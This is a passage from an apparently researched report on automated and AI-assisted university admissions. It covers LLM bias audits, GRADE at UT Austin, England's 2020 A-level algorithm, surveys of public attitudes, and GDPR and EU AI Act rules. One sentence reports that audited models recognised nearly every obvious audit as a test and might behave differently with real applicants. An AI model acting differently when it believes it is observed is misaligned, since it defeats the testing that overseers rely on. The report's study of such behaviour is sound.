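Lira and colleagues, by contrast, found almost no relationship between their model's scores and applicants' backgrounds. The average gap between demographic groups was 0.05 or 0.06 standard deviations, compared with 0.38 for test scores. The two studies used different essays. UC's applicants wrote nearly 1,400 words on average and chose among several prompts. Lira and colleagues also suggest that personal qualities are more evenly distributed than the topics students choose or the words they use. Showing leadership, for example, may depend less on family income than writing about astronomy does.

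If this explanation is right, a model trained to find named qualities is less likely to use signs of wealth than one trained to predict a committee's verdict from anything in the text. Training a model to predict student success would not necessarily avoid this problem. When Lira and colleagues trained a model to predict graduation directly from the essays, it did better than the seven qualities, with an AUC of 0.626 compared with at most 0.568. They do not report what else in the essays the model used. But the odds of graduating were about a third higher for students with two college-educated parents than for those with none, after the researchers controlled for test scores and other differences. A model could therefore improve its predictions by recognising the children of graduates.

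Later work has also found information about academic performance in application essays. *The topography of thought* (2024) reports that students whose essays covered a wider range of ideas later got better grades. To check whether these students were simply good at writing essays for class, the researchers looked only at fields such as engineering and nursing, where essays count for less. The relationship remained but was weak.

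The essays in two of these three studies were also written before ChatGPT, and those in *The topography of thought* came from students who had already had time to earn college grades. Applicants can now have software write in whatever style they think will score well, and Lira and colleagues expected wealthier applicants to be better at this.

The first evidence on this point does not support them. *Estimating the Prevalence of Generative AI Use in Medical School Application Essays* (2026) describes a test of 3,000 essays from the 2023–24 cycle with GPTZero, a program that estimates how likely it is that a person wrote a text. The estimates did not differ significantly by socioeconomic status. They were 8 percent lower for applicants who needed a visa, which could mean that these applicants used AI more or that the detector misjudged their English. The study cannot show who used AI most skilfully,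 since a detector may miss their essays.

### Bias in large language models

An LLM's preferences come from its general training, not from the university's past decisions. It therefore need not copy the committee's preferences, but nobody at the university chose the ones it has. Researchers look for these preferences by giving a model many invented applications and checking whether details such as family income change its decisions.

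*'Rich Dad, Poor Lad'* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2025) tested four freely available models, Qwen 2, Mistral v0.3, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, on college admissions using 30,000 invented applicants. Across 5 million prompts, the models were asked for either a decision alone or a decision with an explanation. They consistently favoured applicants from poorer backgrounds, even when academic performance was the same. The preference was stronger when the models had to explain their decisions, and the explanations cited the applicant's disadvantage as a reason for leniency.

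*FairCoder* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite in college admissions, where the models it tested favoured applicants from high-income families. The study presented decisions in hiring, education and healthcare as programming tasks, because models that refuse an openly biased request may still show bias in the code they write. Its dataset had about 1,000 samples.

The two studies differed in their models, their applicants and the form of the task, so we cannot tell which difference reversed the result. Changing the model alone may be enough to reverse it. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites controlled comparisons of student selection in which the size and even the direction of the bias changed from one model version to another. Developers have since replaced the four 2024 models in Nghiem and colleagues' audit, so its result may not apply to a system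 a university would buy today.

The form of the question can also affect whether a model shows bias. Earlier work on charitable aid found that models favoured minority applicants when rating requests one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking requests side by side. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage, using 40,726 requests to five models and applications that differed only in the applicant's name. None of the 36 planned comparisons showed a statistically reliable effect after correction for the number of comparisons. The method could detect bias, because it picked up differences that the researchers had deliberately planted.

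The study did find that models favoured whichever candidate came first in a list, an effect as large as any demographic effect it measured. The models also recognised nearly every obvious audit as a test, so they might behave differently with real applicants. The study did not include university admissions, and names carry less information than a full application, so it does not overturn the two admissions audits. Its findings still make it risky to rely on any single audit, including one that finds no bias. A university would have to test the exact model version it plans to use, with its own instructions and realistic files, and repeat the test after each update.

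Even a reliable result would need interpretation. Favouring a poorer applicant over a richer one with the same grades is a statistical bias, but many universities ask their reviewers to consider disadvantage. The objection is that the model's developer, rather than the university, has in effect decided how much disadvantage should count.

Defenders of LLMs can reply that human reviewers have biases too, and that these are harder to measure. Researchers can submit the same file to a model thousands of times with one detail changed, but a committee would notice the repetition. But a strict or prejudiced UCLA reviewer affects somewhat under a thousand files a season, while a model that scored every application would apply the same preference to all 145,000.

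### The case for a fixed formula

The strongest argument for automation is that experts are often worse than a simple formula at combining information. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) pooled studies of hiring and academic admissions in which either experts formed an overall judgement from the information about each candidate, or a fixed formula, such as a weighted sum, combined it. The formulas better predicted employees' job performance, promotion and training results, and students' grades, even when the experts knew the job and the organisation well.

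A formula has the advantage of giving the same weight to the same grade in every file, whereas a reviewer may be stricter in the morning than in the afternoon, or be impressed by one detail and overlook another. The California auditor's figures on Berkeley's reviewers suggest that such differences can be large. This seriously challenges anyone who defends holistic review by arguing that experienced readers are better at spotting who will succeed academically.

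Comparisons between formulas and human judgment do not justify every kind of automation, though. The formulas in those comparisons predict performance, while a model trained on past decisions predicts what the committee would decide. Such a model may be more consistent than the committee, but it will also reproduce the committee's prejudices, as happened at St George's.

The finding concerns how to combine information, some of which can come from human judgement, so it also doesn't mean that people should stop reading applications. Reviewers could read an essay and rate the applicant's perseverance, for example, and a formula could then combine that rating with grades and other scores. If the total alone determined admission, this would still be decision automation, but it would need no machine learning and the university could publish the weights.

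Holistic review also has aims other than good grades. A university may want students who will contribute to the campus, or a class with enough cellists or future rural doctors. A formula could in principle serve these aims, but someone would first have to decide how to measure them. Lira and colleagues note that colleges have no explicit, agreed priorities for what their admissions decisions should achieve. Without a record of what students went on to contribute, nobody can fit a formula to that aim or check whether reviewers judge it well.

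## Objections to being judged by a machine

Some objections would remain even if a model chose students as well as the best committee, because they concern how a university treats its applicants. An automated system that explained its decisions and allowed appeals would answer several, but not all, of these objections. Human committees often fall short of the same standards.

### Reasons for a rejection

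A rejection can change the course of someone's life, so a university arguably owes the applicant a reason that they can understand and dispute. A model of past decisions can show that committees usually rejected people with similar files, but this explains the prediction without justifying the rejection. Even the workshop's linear regression, whose arithmetic anyone could follow, could show only how much a low GRE score had counted against an applicant, not why it should count that much.

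Equally accurate models can also make different decisions about the same applicant. Suppose two models each decide 800 of 1,000 files correctly. Each is wrong about 200 applicants, and if those are different applicants, the models' decisions differ for 400. Whether any of those 400 is admitted depends on which model the university chose, and an applicant could hardly accept that as a reason.

These are problems with particular models more than with automation. A university with a published formula could tell an applicant that she needed 85 points and had 82, and she could check the sum. If she thought the weights were wrong, she would know which ones to dispute.

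Admissions committees rarely explain their decisions. Rejected applicants in the United States get "only a form letter with no explanation", according to Student Privacy Compass' *The Tangled Web of College Admissions, Data, and Privacy*. UCLA could not always give the state auditor a documented reason for its admissions decisions.

Sometimes a decision depends on who else applied, as with Lee and colleagues' cellist. Dong, Garg and Dean likewise point out in *Capacity Constraints Make Admissions Processes Less Predictable* that decisions about different applicants are not independent. An honest explanation for a rejection might be that too many other good physicists applied that year. A committee could give that explanation if it chose to, and an auditor can at least ask a reviewer what they thought of a file and challenge the answer.

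### Someone to answer for the decision

When an admissions committee makes a bad decision, people can question its members. If a model makes the decision, responsibility is split among its developers, the officials who bought it and the past reviewers whose decisions it learned from, none of whom considered the applicant.

As the St George's case shows, an institution can remain legally responsible after it automates, while its staff feel less responsible for the results. A university could reduce this risk by naming an official who approves the criteria, checks the results and can switch the system off.

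That would not satisfy people who think an applicant should be turned away only by a person who has considered them as an individual. Their objection would rule out automated rejection, however accurate the system. It has less force against rules like UC's guarantee, which only offer places, although every guaranteed place leaves one fewer for other applicants.

Human review does not ensure that anyone is accountable for an admissions decision. At UCLA, two readers and the selection staff share responsibility for each decision. At Berkeley, favours for well-connected applicants came to light only through a state audit.

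### Appeals

An appeal achieves little if the university runs the same model on the same file, because the answer will be the same. Someone needs the authority to change the decision, and the applicant needs to know enough about the reasons for it to challenge them. Some laws also give people a right to human involvement in such decisions.

A university could meet these conditions and still automate its first decisions. UCLA did not offer admission to about 131,000 first-year applicants for fall 2025. If a model had rejected them and one in ten had appealed, having two people read each appeal would have required about 26,000 reads, less than a tenth of the current work.

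But the tenth who appealed would not be a random sample. Students with an experienced counselor are more likely to know that they can appeal and how to make a case. An applicant who believes the computer must be right may not try. The university would also have to keep some places free, or an applicant could win the appeal and find the class full. Committees that accept appeals also face both problems, but in a fully automated process an appeal might be the only time a person read the file.

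### A human reader for a personal essay

Application essays often ask people to write about hardship, family or what they care about most. It can seem disrespectful for a university to ask applicants to confide these things and then have nobody read them. Gary Clark, who directs admissions at UCLA, told the Los Angeles Times that the university's side of the process "needs to mirror the human process on the other side". This sense of an unequal exchange may partly explain the angry reaction when applicants to UNC-Chapel Hill learned that software was evaluating their essays.

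A better explanation or an appeal does not answer this objection, because the complaint is that nobody read the essay in the first place. The objection rules out full automation where a university asks for personal writing, but not where it decides on grades alone, so a university could avoid it by dropping the essay. Telling applicants in advance that software will read their essays would be more honest, but anyone who wanted to attend would still have to accept the arrangement.

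Human readers do not always give essays careful attention. Virginia Tech's readers spend an average of two minutes on each short essay, and a tired reader may take in very little. Applicants who have ChatGPT write their essays have a weaker claim to a person's attention, though a university cannot reliably identify them.

Colleges can use AI and still have people listen to applicants. Caltech's dean of undergraduate admissions, Ashley Pallie, defended its AI interviews as a way to bring the student's voice back into applications. About a tenth of recent early applicants took part, and faculty and admissions officers watched the recordings. The American association of college admission counselors takes a similar middle position. Its ethics guide now has a section on AI, in which the association asks colleges to use it in ways consistent with transparency, fairness and respect for students'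 dignity, but does not tell them to avoid it.

### Writing for the scoring system

Applicants who know what a system rewards will write to suit it. For example, a model that scores signs of leadership highly encourages everyone to describe a time they led a team, even people with something more interesting to say. The model's scores might still match those of trained raters on old essays, while new essays become less informative because applicants all write to the same plan.

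Applicants tailor their essays to human readers too. UCLA publishes its criteria, and a counselor who has worked as a reader can tell students what impressed her. But a human reader can get bored with the hundredth version of the same story and mark it down, while a fixed model will give it the same high score every time. Anyone with access to the model, or a good imitation, could also submit draft after draft and keep whatever raised the score. The heroin sentence in Lira and colleagues' study showed that text can score highly without making sense.

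A university could make its scoring harder to game by keeping the rules secret, but applicants would then be less likely to get a useful reason for a decision or be able to prepare an appeal. Publishing the weights given to grades and class rank is less of a problem because it does not tell anyone how to fake them, though it may influence which courses students take. The objection therefore applies mainly to automated essay scoring. A person who read the essays could catch the worst cases, but would not stop applicants from writing for the model if its score still counted.

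### What students and the public think

Despite these arguments, the best-known survey found that students preferred AI to human judgement. Marcinkowski, Kieslich and colleagues (2020), in *Implications of AI (Un-)Fairness in Higher Education Admissions*, surveyed 304 students at a large German university in June 2019. The students read a short description of how committees fill places on oversubscribed programmes, and then read that AI could take over this task by analysing applicants' data and recommending whom to accept.

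They rated the algorithm and the committee from 1 to 5. For the statement "The selection of applicants is fair", the algorithm averaged 3.42 and the committee 2.97. The gap was much wider for "The procedure is unbiased", where the algorithm averaged 4.16 and the committee 2.36.

Marcinkowski and colleagues treat the second statement as a measure of whether the procedure is fair. But a procedure can be unbiased and still give applicants no reasons and no appeal, so these ratings don't address most of the objections above. Students may also have assumed that a person would act on the AI's recommendations. German universities already fill most places by school grades, so automation would change less there than at UCLA.

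The students, who had all already won a place at university, also imagined that an algorithm had rejected them. On average, they slightly disagreed that they would avoid the university (2.75) or protest against the system (2.62). The researchers did not ask how they would react to rejection by a committee, so we cannot tell whether the algorithm made any difference.

In a representative survey at Heinrich Heine University Düsseldorf, Kieslich and colleagues found that students were critical of AI that makes decisions about them, though most approved of AI in university administration.

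Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2023), in *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines*, tested how much human involvement affects how fair people think a decision procedure is. They recruited 1,598 people in the US through an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person read about one of four ways of making decisions, applied to school admissions, policing and the placement of refugees, and rated its fairness from 1 to 7. In the admissions case, the aim was to predict whether an applicant would graduate.

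| How the school decides | Average fairness rating |
|---|---|
| The admissions board decides without an algorithm | 5.15 |
| The board sees an algorithm's prediction but always makes its own assessment | 5.29 |
| The board usually relies on the algorithm alone | 4.86 |
| The algorithm decides and nobody can override it | 4.70 |

The small difference between the first two could be due to chance, but both scored reliably higher than the other two. A board that usually followed the algorithm did little to reassure people. Full automation still scored above the scale's midpoint of 4, so on average participants considered it less fair, but not unfair. The sample was highly educated and 63 percent male, and men and more educated participants tended to give higher fairness ratings.

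Across all three settings, participants thought the algorithm alone was about as accurate as people alone, but rated it as less fair. The gap in fairness ratings remained after Hermstrüwer and Langenbach adjusted for perceived accuracy. This is the most direct evidence that some of the dislike would persist even if the model were better, though they did not ask whether participants objected to the lack of reasons, the lack of an appeal or something else.

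More recent US polls show stronger opposition. In April 2026, Quinnipiac University found that 59 percent of Americans opposed colleges using AI tools to screen applications, while 30 percent supported it. Poets&Quants for Undergrads reports that Quinnipiac's polls use random samples of more than 1,000 adults. The published wording does not define "screening", so some respondents may have pictured software that rejects applicants and others software that sorts files.

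In a survey of 1,000 recent applicants reported by EdScoop (2024), only 26 percent wanted to ban AI from the admissions process, while 74 percent wanted clear guidelines on how it can be used for college applications. This is weak evidence that applicants would accept being judged by a model, because much of the survey was about their own use of AI, for example to write essays, and many respondents may have had that in mind.

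Evidence on parents is less direct. *Parents losing trust in AI as schools ramp up usage* (The Hill, 2025) reports that almost 70 percent of parents did not want their children's grades and other personal information put into AI software. The figure comes from the PDK poll, an annual US survey about schools, which interviewed 1,005 adults in June 2025 (Education Week, 2025). The question was not about university admissions, but a model that judged applicants would need the same kind of data.

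### Why the surveys disagree

The results differ partly because the researchers asked different questions. Someone can believe, without contradiction, that an algorithm is less biased than a committee, that its decisions are somewhat less fair overall, and that colleges should not use it. Marcinkowski and colleagues asked about bias and fairness, Hermstrüwer and Langenbach asked about fairness, and Quinnipiac asked whether colleges should use algorithms.

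People may also be more willing to accept a machine when they distrust the person it would replace. The German students rated a committee and an algorithm side by side, and had little faith that the committee was unbiased. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's participants each saw only one procedure, and gave human admissions boards high ratings. In the policing case, where they trusted the human decision-maker less, they rated the police officer (4.51) and the algorithm (4.50) almost equally.

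In an online study of 200 people, Niklas Kuehl and colleagues gave participants identical, thorough explanations of a high-stakes decision made by either a person or an automated system. Participants rated the automated system as fairer. If this result holds for admissions, people may prefer human judgement partly because they expect humans to explain themselves better, though university committees seldom do.

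Experience with AI could make people more or less willing to accept it. Mathematics and science students in the German survey were less inclined to protest against an algorithm, and the researchers suggest that they knew more about such systems. But the PDK poll found that support for teachers using AI to plan lessons fell from 62 percent in 2024 to 49 percent in 2025, when more people had presumably seen the results of using it. The participants in the admissions workshop had just spent two hours finding out what their models got wrong, which may have affected their views.

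No study has varied all these conditions together, and the surveys also differ in country, year and sample. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), a review of earlier research, concluded that people's ideas of a fair outcome vary widely with the task and the design of the algorithm. None of the surveys described here studied people who had lost a university place because of a real algorithm.

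### England's A-level grades in 2020

In England, thousands of students had that experience in August 2020. Because of COVID-19, the government had cancelled that summer's exams, including A-levels, which most university applicants take at 18. English universities usually make offers that depend on A-level grades. An algorithm set those grades instead, but did not itself admit or reject anyone.

Ofqual, the exam regulator, asked schools to estimate each student's grade and rank the students in each subject. It expected teachers to be generous, so it did not simply accept their estimates. For larger groups, its algorithm took the school's results in the subject from up to three previous years and adjusted them for differences in students' earlier exam results. This produced a set of grades for the school, which the algorithm assigned to students in order of rank.

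Suppose a school had 20 students in a subject, and the adjusted past results allowed two As, eight Bs, eight Cs and two Ds. If the teachers had estimated As for the top five, the students ranked third to fifth would still get Bs. One of them might have done excellent work all year and need an A for university. She would get a B because earlier students at her school had seldom done better, however good her own work was.

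Students in very small groups received their teachers' estimates, because past results were too sparse to be reliable. This helped private schools, which tend to have smaller classes.

When the results came out on August 13, about 39 percent of grades were lower than the teachers' estimates and about 2 percent were higher. Many students missed the conditions of their university offers. Students could not challenge their place in the teachers' ranking, and only their school could appeal for them, on limited grounds. The government had promised that results in practice exams could support an appeal, but Ofqual published the rules for this on August 15 and withdrew them within hours.

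Students protested outside the Department for Education in London, many of them angry at the algorithm. On August 17 the government and Ofqual relented and agreed to give each student the teachers' estimate or the algorithm's grade, whichever was higher. Ofqual's chief regulator resigned the following week, while the education secretary stayed in office.

The algorithm largely kept national results close to those of earlier years, as Ofqual wanted. But a system also has to be fair to each individual, as P7 said of the workshop's models. The students had no satisfactory reason for their grades and no effective appeal, and those objections would have applied even if the national figures had been perfect.

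The protests are weaker evidence that students preferred human judgement in general. The new policy could raise a grade but never lower one, so students had good reason to welcome it whoever had made the estimates. It also pushed the share of top grades well above the previous year's. By the time of the reversal, some university courses were full, so some students who now had the grades they needed had to wait a year for their place.

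## Where support ends and automation begins

Universities that use software in admissions usually stress that people still make the decisions, but that can be true of very different arrangements. Suppose two universities use the same model to score 10,000 applicants each. At one, two reviewers read and rate every file before they see the score, and a third reviewer reads the file if the ratings and the score differ widely. At the other, staff read the 3,000 files with the highest scores and glance at the rest before confirming the rejections. Both universities can call the model decision support, but at the second it has largely determined the outcome for 7,000 people. Whether a system supports reviewers or automates their decisions depends on how staff use it, whatever the university calls it.

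### Tests of the workflow

A reviewer who reads the file first can form an opinion and compare that opinion with the software's output, but one who sees the output first may read the file looking for reasons to agree. This is a form of automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without checking it enough. The same thing can happen without software, as when Berkeley's second reviewers could see the first rating. It therefore matters whether someone reads each file and whether they do so before seeing the output.

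It also matters whether the output decides who gets a full reading. At St George's, people made the final choice, but only among the applicants the program had selected for interview. A screening tool can support the choice of whom to admit and still automate most of the rejections. Its wrongful rejections are hard to find because nobody reads those applicants' files.

A reviewer's power to overrule the software is worth little if using it takes too much effort. If agreeing takes one click and disagreeing takes a written explanation, a tired reviewer with sixty files left will probably agree too often. A university can reduce this pressure by asking for a short reason in both cases.

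The last test is how often reviewers overrule the output. A low rate is ambiguous, since the software may be right or the reviewers may not be checking. A university can separate the two by hiding the score on a random sample of files. Suppose reviewers reject 98 percent of low-scoring applicants when they can see the score, but only 90 percent when they can't. Among 5,000 low-scoring applicants, showing the scores would lead to about 400 extra rejections. The comparison measures how much the score influences reviewers' decisions, but not which decisions are better.

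### GRADE at the University of Texas

The GRADE system at the University of Texas at Austin is a good case for these tests because its developers described the workflow in detail. In the early 1990s, the computer science department received about 200 PhD applications a year, and at least two reviewers read each one. By 2013, it received almost three times as many. Waters and Miikkulainen (2013), in *GRADE*, estimated that at that volume the old process would take about 1,400 reviews and 700 hours of faculty time.

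GRADE was trained on past decisions about 1,467 applications from 2009 to 2012. It used grades, test scores, previous universities, research interests and the wording of recommendation letters. Like the workshop's linear regression, it added up weighted features, but it then turned the total, *s*, into a probability of admission with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)). A total of 0 gives a probability of 50 percent, and −2 gives about 12 percent. The training method penalised large weights, which left only 58 of the 427 features with any weight.

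The system converted each probability into a score from 0 to 5, like the ones reviewers gave. It also listed the applicant's two strongest and two weakest attributes, judged by how much the probability would change if the applicant had other people's values for that attribute. In 2013 the scores of the 588 new applicants determined how much work reviewers had to do.

| GRADE's score | Prediction | Applicants | Required of the reviewer |
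|---|---|---|---|
| Above 4.4 | Likely admit | 27 | Quick check |
| Above 3.83 and up to 4.4 | Possible admit | 148 | Full review |
| 3.83 or below | Likely reject | 413 | Quick check |

In a quick check, the reviewer looked for information the model did not have, such as publications, awards and the reputations of the letter writers. Reviewers only had to enter a score if they disagreed with GRADE's, in which case they also had to do a full review. The committee then re-sorted the applicants, using GRADE's score for anyone without a human one. It gave 103 applications a second round of reviews, mostly those near the cut-off, and made the final decisions in a meeting.

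A full review took about 20 minutes and a check about four. Waters and Miikkulainen estimated that the process took 145 hours instead of 549, a saving of 74 percent. Their estimate leaves out 150 reviews that committee members did against the chair's instructions. At 20 minutes each, these would raise the total to 195 hours and reduce the saving to about 64 percent. Waters and Miikkulainen call the extra reviews unnecessary because they did not affect the outcome, but some faculty members may have done them because they did not want to rely on the score.

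#### Support for some applicants, near-automation for others

Waters and Miikkulainen presented GRADE as support because a person looked at every application and the committee made every final decision. They wrote that GRADE "does not determine who is admitted or rejected". But reviewers saw the score before they looked at the file, and for 440 of the 588 applicants the score meant no full review was required.

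Disagreeing also took much more work than agreeing. Each of the nine committee members had about 49 files. Checking them would take a little over three hours, while full reviews would have taken more than sixteen.

Reviewers did not approve everything, however. Of the 440 files, 362 received only a check. The other 78, or 18 percent, must have had at least one full review, though not always because a reviewer disagreed with the score. (Waters and Miikkulainen also give 362 as the total number of full reviews, which looks like a mistake, but their estimate of 145 hours is consistent with both figures.) Reviewers made their largest corrections to scores that GRADE had put between 1 and 2. They raised these to between 2 and 4, possibly because they could see the applicants' publications. The committee still rejected many of these applicants.

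GRADE supported reviewers' decisions on the 148 applicants in the middle, but it came close to automating decisions on the 413 at the bottom, because the model's score stood unless a reviewer chose to do several times as much work. Some of those 413 may have been rejected without anyone reading their statement of purpose. The model did not use these statements because they had not improved its predictions, and Waters and Miikkulainen do not mention them among the things to look for in a check.

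The evidence that GRADE was accurate is weaker than it looks. It matched 87.1 percent of the committee's decisions in 2013, but a program that rejected everyone would have matched 84.4 percent. Waters and Miikkulainen put more weight on GRADE's ability to identify about half of the rejected applicants with almost no mistakes. But reviewers saw its scores before deciding, so the model influenced the decisions used to test it.

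A 2012 trial avoided this problem by hiding the output from reviewers, but the published accuracy figures come from 2013. Waters and Miikkulainen also expected the training data to grow with each year's decisions. Later versions of the model would be trained partly on decisions that earlier versions had influenced.

#### Criticism and withdrawal

Few people outside the department knew about GRADE until late 2020, when its developers were due to speak to physicists at the University of Maryland. The day before the talk, Yasmeen Musthafa, a PhD student in plasma physics, criticised the system on Twitter. During the talk, the department tweeted that it no longer used GRADE and mentioned the potential to "encode bias" in such systems. According to The Register's *Uni revealed it killed off its PhD-applicant screening AI* (2020), the university then said it had stopped using the software in early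 2020 because it had become difficult to maintain. Both reasons may be true, but only the potential for bias supports the critics' case.

Much of the criticism was about the model copying the committee's preferences. The developers replied that when they had included gender and ethnicity as features, the model gave them zero weight, which they took as evidence that reviewers had not used either one. That does not follow, because a model trained in this way can give a feature zero weight when other features carry the same information. For example, critics quoted by Inside Higher Ed suggested that GRADE might undervalue women's colleges and historically Black universities. Manish Raghavan, who researched bias in algorithms at Cornell University, was surprised that nobody seemed to have audited how scores differed between demographic groups.

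Steve Rolston, who chaired Maryland's physics department, questioned the value of human review. He told Inside Higher Ed that if a reviewer hears that the algorithm advised rejection, "that will inevitably bias the way you look at it". The university replied that at least one faculty member evaluated applicants at every stage. This addresses the charge that nobody looked at the files, but not Rolston's concern about reviewers seeing the algorithm's advice first. When The Register asked whether applicants had been told about the algorithm, the university declined to answer.

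### Data protection law and the SCHUFA ruling

European law uses two tests for systems like GRADE, one based on how much the output affects the decision and the other on what the system is for. The first is older and comes from Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It gives people the right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Automated processing can mean a simple points formula as well as AI.

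The law firm Bristows explains in *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* that the EU's highest court treats this as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person never invokes it. There are exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, that a law authorises or that the person has explicitly agreed to. A university that relies on a contract or consent must still let the applicant ask for human intervention and contest the decision.

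The Court of Justice of the European Union made it harder for a university to argue that a decision is not "solely" automated because someone approves each result. *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculated the probability that a person would repay a loan and sent it to lenders. SCHUFA could argue that it only supplied a number and that the lender made the decision. The Court held that the number was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

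This conclusion depended on what lenders did with the scores. *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, by the barristers' chambers Cloisters, notes that the German court that referred the case had found that a low score led a bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases". Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, describes a second reason: avoiding a gap in protection. People subject to an automated decision are entitled to meaningful information about its logic. If only the bank's refusal counted as the automated decision, the agency that understood the score might not have to explain it, and the bank might not be able to.

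The ruling's reasoning could apply to a university that buys scores from a software company, although the case was not about universities. If reviewers rejected almost everyone with a low score, the score could count as the decision even if a person had confirmed each rejection. A university that built its own model would both produce the score and act on it, so the main question would be whether its reviewers did more than approve the result.

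It is not clear how often reviewers would have to depart from a score to avoid this outcome. European law would not normally cover a department in Texas, but GRADE's figures illustrate the difficulty. Reviewers kept the score for at least 82 percent of the files they had to check. Some people would call that "almost all cases", but others would see the rest as proof of real human judgement. A university could defend itself better if it recorded both how often its reviewers disagreed with a score and how often they changed the outcome.

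### The AI Act's category for admissions

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to their intended purpose, and it classes those intended to determine admission to education at any level as high-risk. High-risk systems are legal, but their providers must meet requirements that include accuracy and human oversight. The Act applies only to AI, so a points formula written by university officials would probably fall outside it even where Article 22 of the GDPR applied.

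Having a person make the final decision does not take a system out of the category. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) are explicit about this: human oversight is something the Act requires of high-risk systems, so a provider cannot avoid the classification just by adding it. What matters is the task. Article 6(3) of the Act exempts a system from the category if it meets any one of four conditions:

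- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
- It detects patterns in decisions, or departures from earlier patterns, and does not replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review.
- It performs a task that prepares for an assessment.

None of these exemptions applies to a system that profiles people, which is always high-risk under the text of the Act reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate someone, for example to predict their performance or behaviour. This matters in admissions because predicting how well an applicant will do, or whether a committee will want them, is a way of evaluating that person.

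The table applies the draft guidelines to the kinds of software that universities use or workshop participants proposed. The classifications marked "probably" are inferences from the Commission's general rules, not examples it gives.

| What the software does | Status under the draft | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Extracts transcript data, sorts files by level of study or flags duplicates | Exempt | It does not judge the applicant |
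| Arranges facts from the file under fixed headings | Probably exempt | It resembles data extraction |
| Writes a summary of strengths and weaknesses | Probably high-risk | It evaluates the applicant |
| Scores or ranks applicants, as GRADE did | High-risk | It evaluates applicants and usually profiles them |
| Compares a committee's finished decisions with earlier ones | Exempt if it profiles nobody | It checks patterns after people have decided |
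| Shows a reviewer what a model would have decided | Probably high-risk | It predicts the outcome for a particular applicant |

#### Summaries

The European Commission's *Education and vocational training* guidance gives software that searches, translates and organises application files as an example of what is exempt, but summaries are not among its examples. The general rules are stricter about software that makes value judgements, such as labelling material "useful" or "less useful" to the person assessing it. Every summary involves that kind of judgement about what to leave out.

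For example, a summary might give P5's low grades but omit the jobs she worked as a student. The summary could change the reviewer's opinion of her without stating one. The exemption is meant for systems that do not materially influence the decision, so a provider could not rely only on the summary's neutral wording to claim it.

A provider also could not avoid the rules by splitting its product into parts. If one component extracts the facts, another summarises them and a third suggests a score, the Commission would assess them together as a single system.

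#### Bias checks

The exemption for pattern-checking seems to suit the bias check that P1 proposed, and the Commission's examples include a tool that reviews an admissions committee's past decisions. But under the draft, reviewers must finish their assessment before the software is used, and the software may only compare that assessment with earlier decisions. It must not derive criteria from those decisions and use them to propose a new assessment. A person must then properly review any discrepancy it finds, using the original evidence as well as the software's output.

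P1's version relies on a model that works out criteria from past decisions, and the model's judgement is in effect a new assessment. It may also profile the applicant. A tool that flagged only unusual decisions would be closer to what the Commission allows, but the difference can be small. When reviewers can only admit or reject, telling them that a rejection is unusual also tells them that similar applicants were usually admitted.

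A bias check can also lose the exemption if it profiles the reviewers. In one of the Commission's examples, software that looks for unusual recruitment decisions stays in the high-risk category because it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics, which is profiling. In another, software that tracks how individual teachers grade over time and flags sudden changes is exempt. The main difference is whether the software evaluates the person's characteristics or only their decisions. A tool that identifies one reviewer as unusually harsh could be classified either way, particularly if managers use it to assess staff.

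#### Who decides, and from when

The provider initially judges whether a system is exempt. It must document its reasons and register the system in an EU database, where a university can look it up before buying. Authorities can challenge the classification and fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules.

These duties are not yet in force. They were due to start in August 2026, but amendments known as the AI Omnibus delayed them until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those used in admissions, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. The firm also notes that the guidelines are not binding and that only the CJEU can give an authoritative interpretation. The Commission published the draft guidelines in May 2026, before the amendments took effect, and planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year, according to the compliance company Secure Privacy.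 The classifications of summaries and bias checks could therefore still change.

### Where universities draw the line

American universities have mostly set their own limits. The University of Pennsylvania's distinction between "administrative" and "evaluative" uses is close to the Commission's, and it works well for copying course names and grades into a database. It is less clear for converting grades from different schools to a common scale, because someone has to decide how much an A at one school is worth at another, and that decision affects every applicant from both schools.

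Georgia Tech's transcript reader is easier to classify as administrative because it does not evaluate students. Its errors are easy to correct if someone notices them or the applicant can see what the software entered.

Caltech allows software further into the process, but its AI interviews remain decision support as long as people watch every recording. If the software began to rate the interviews and staff watched only the best-rated ones, the ratings would determine which applicants they saw, even though Caltech could still say that people reviewed the interviews. Virginia Tech already uses a model to score applicants' essays.

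UCLA relies on human readers for first-year applications, which rules out automation by AI at that stage. The workflow still needs checking, because a human score can also determine how much attention a file gets or influence the next reader.

The admission counselors' ethics guide, which added a section on AI in 2025, would not have prevented the University of Texas from using GRADE. But a department that followed the guide's call for transparency could hardly refuse to say whether applicants knew about the algorithm. To be useful to applicants, the answer would also have to explain that a low score could mean a four-minute check instead of a full review.

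## Summaries of the file and flags for unusual applicants

The summaries F6 requested would shorten reviewers' reading, and the flags F2 suggested for "wildcards" would help reviewers give extra attention to applicants who are easy to misjudge.

### How software makes a summary

An application contains forms, scanned transcripts, letters and essays, which the software first turns into text. For scans, it uses optical character recognition (OCR), which identifies the letters and digits in an image. The software then picks out details such as course names and grades.

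Schools mark differently, so the software next puts the grades on one scale. A simple way is to replace each grade with the student's likely position in the class. Students with the top grade are on average at about the 97th percentile if their school gives it to 5 percent of students, but only the 55th if it gives it to 90 percent. The conversion depends on accurate figures for how often each school gives each grade.

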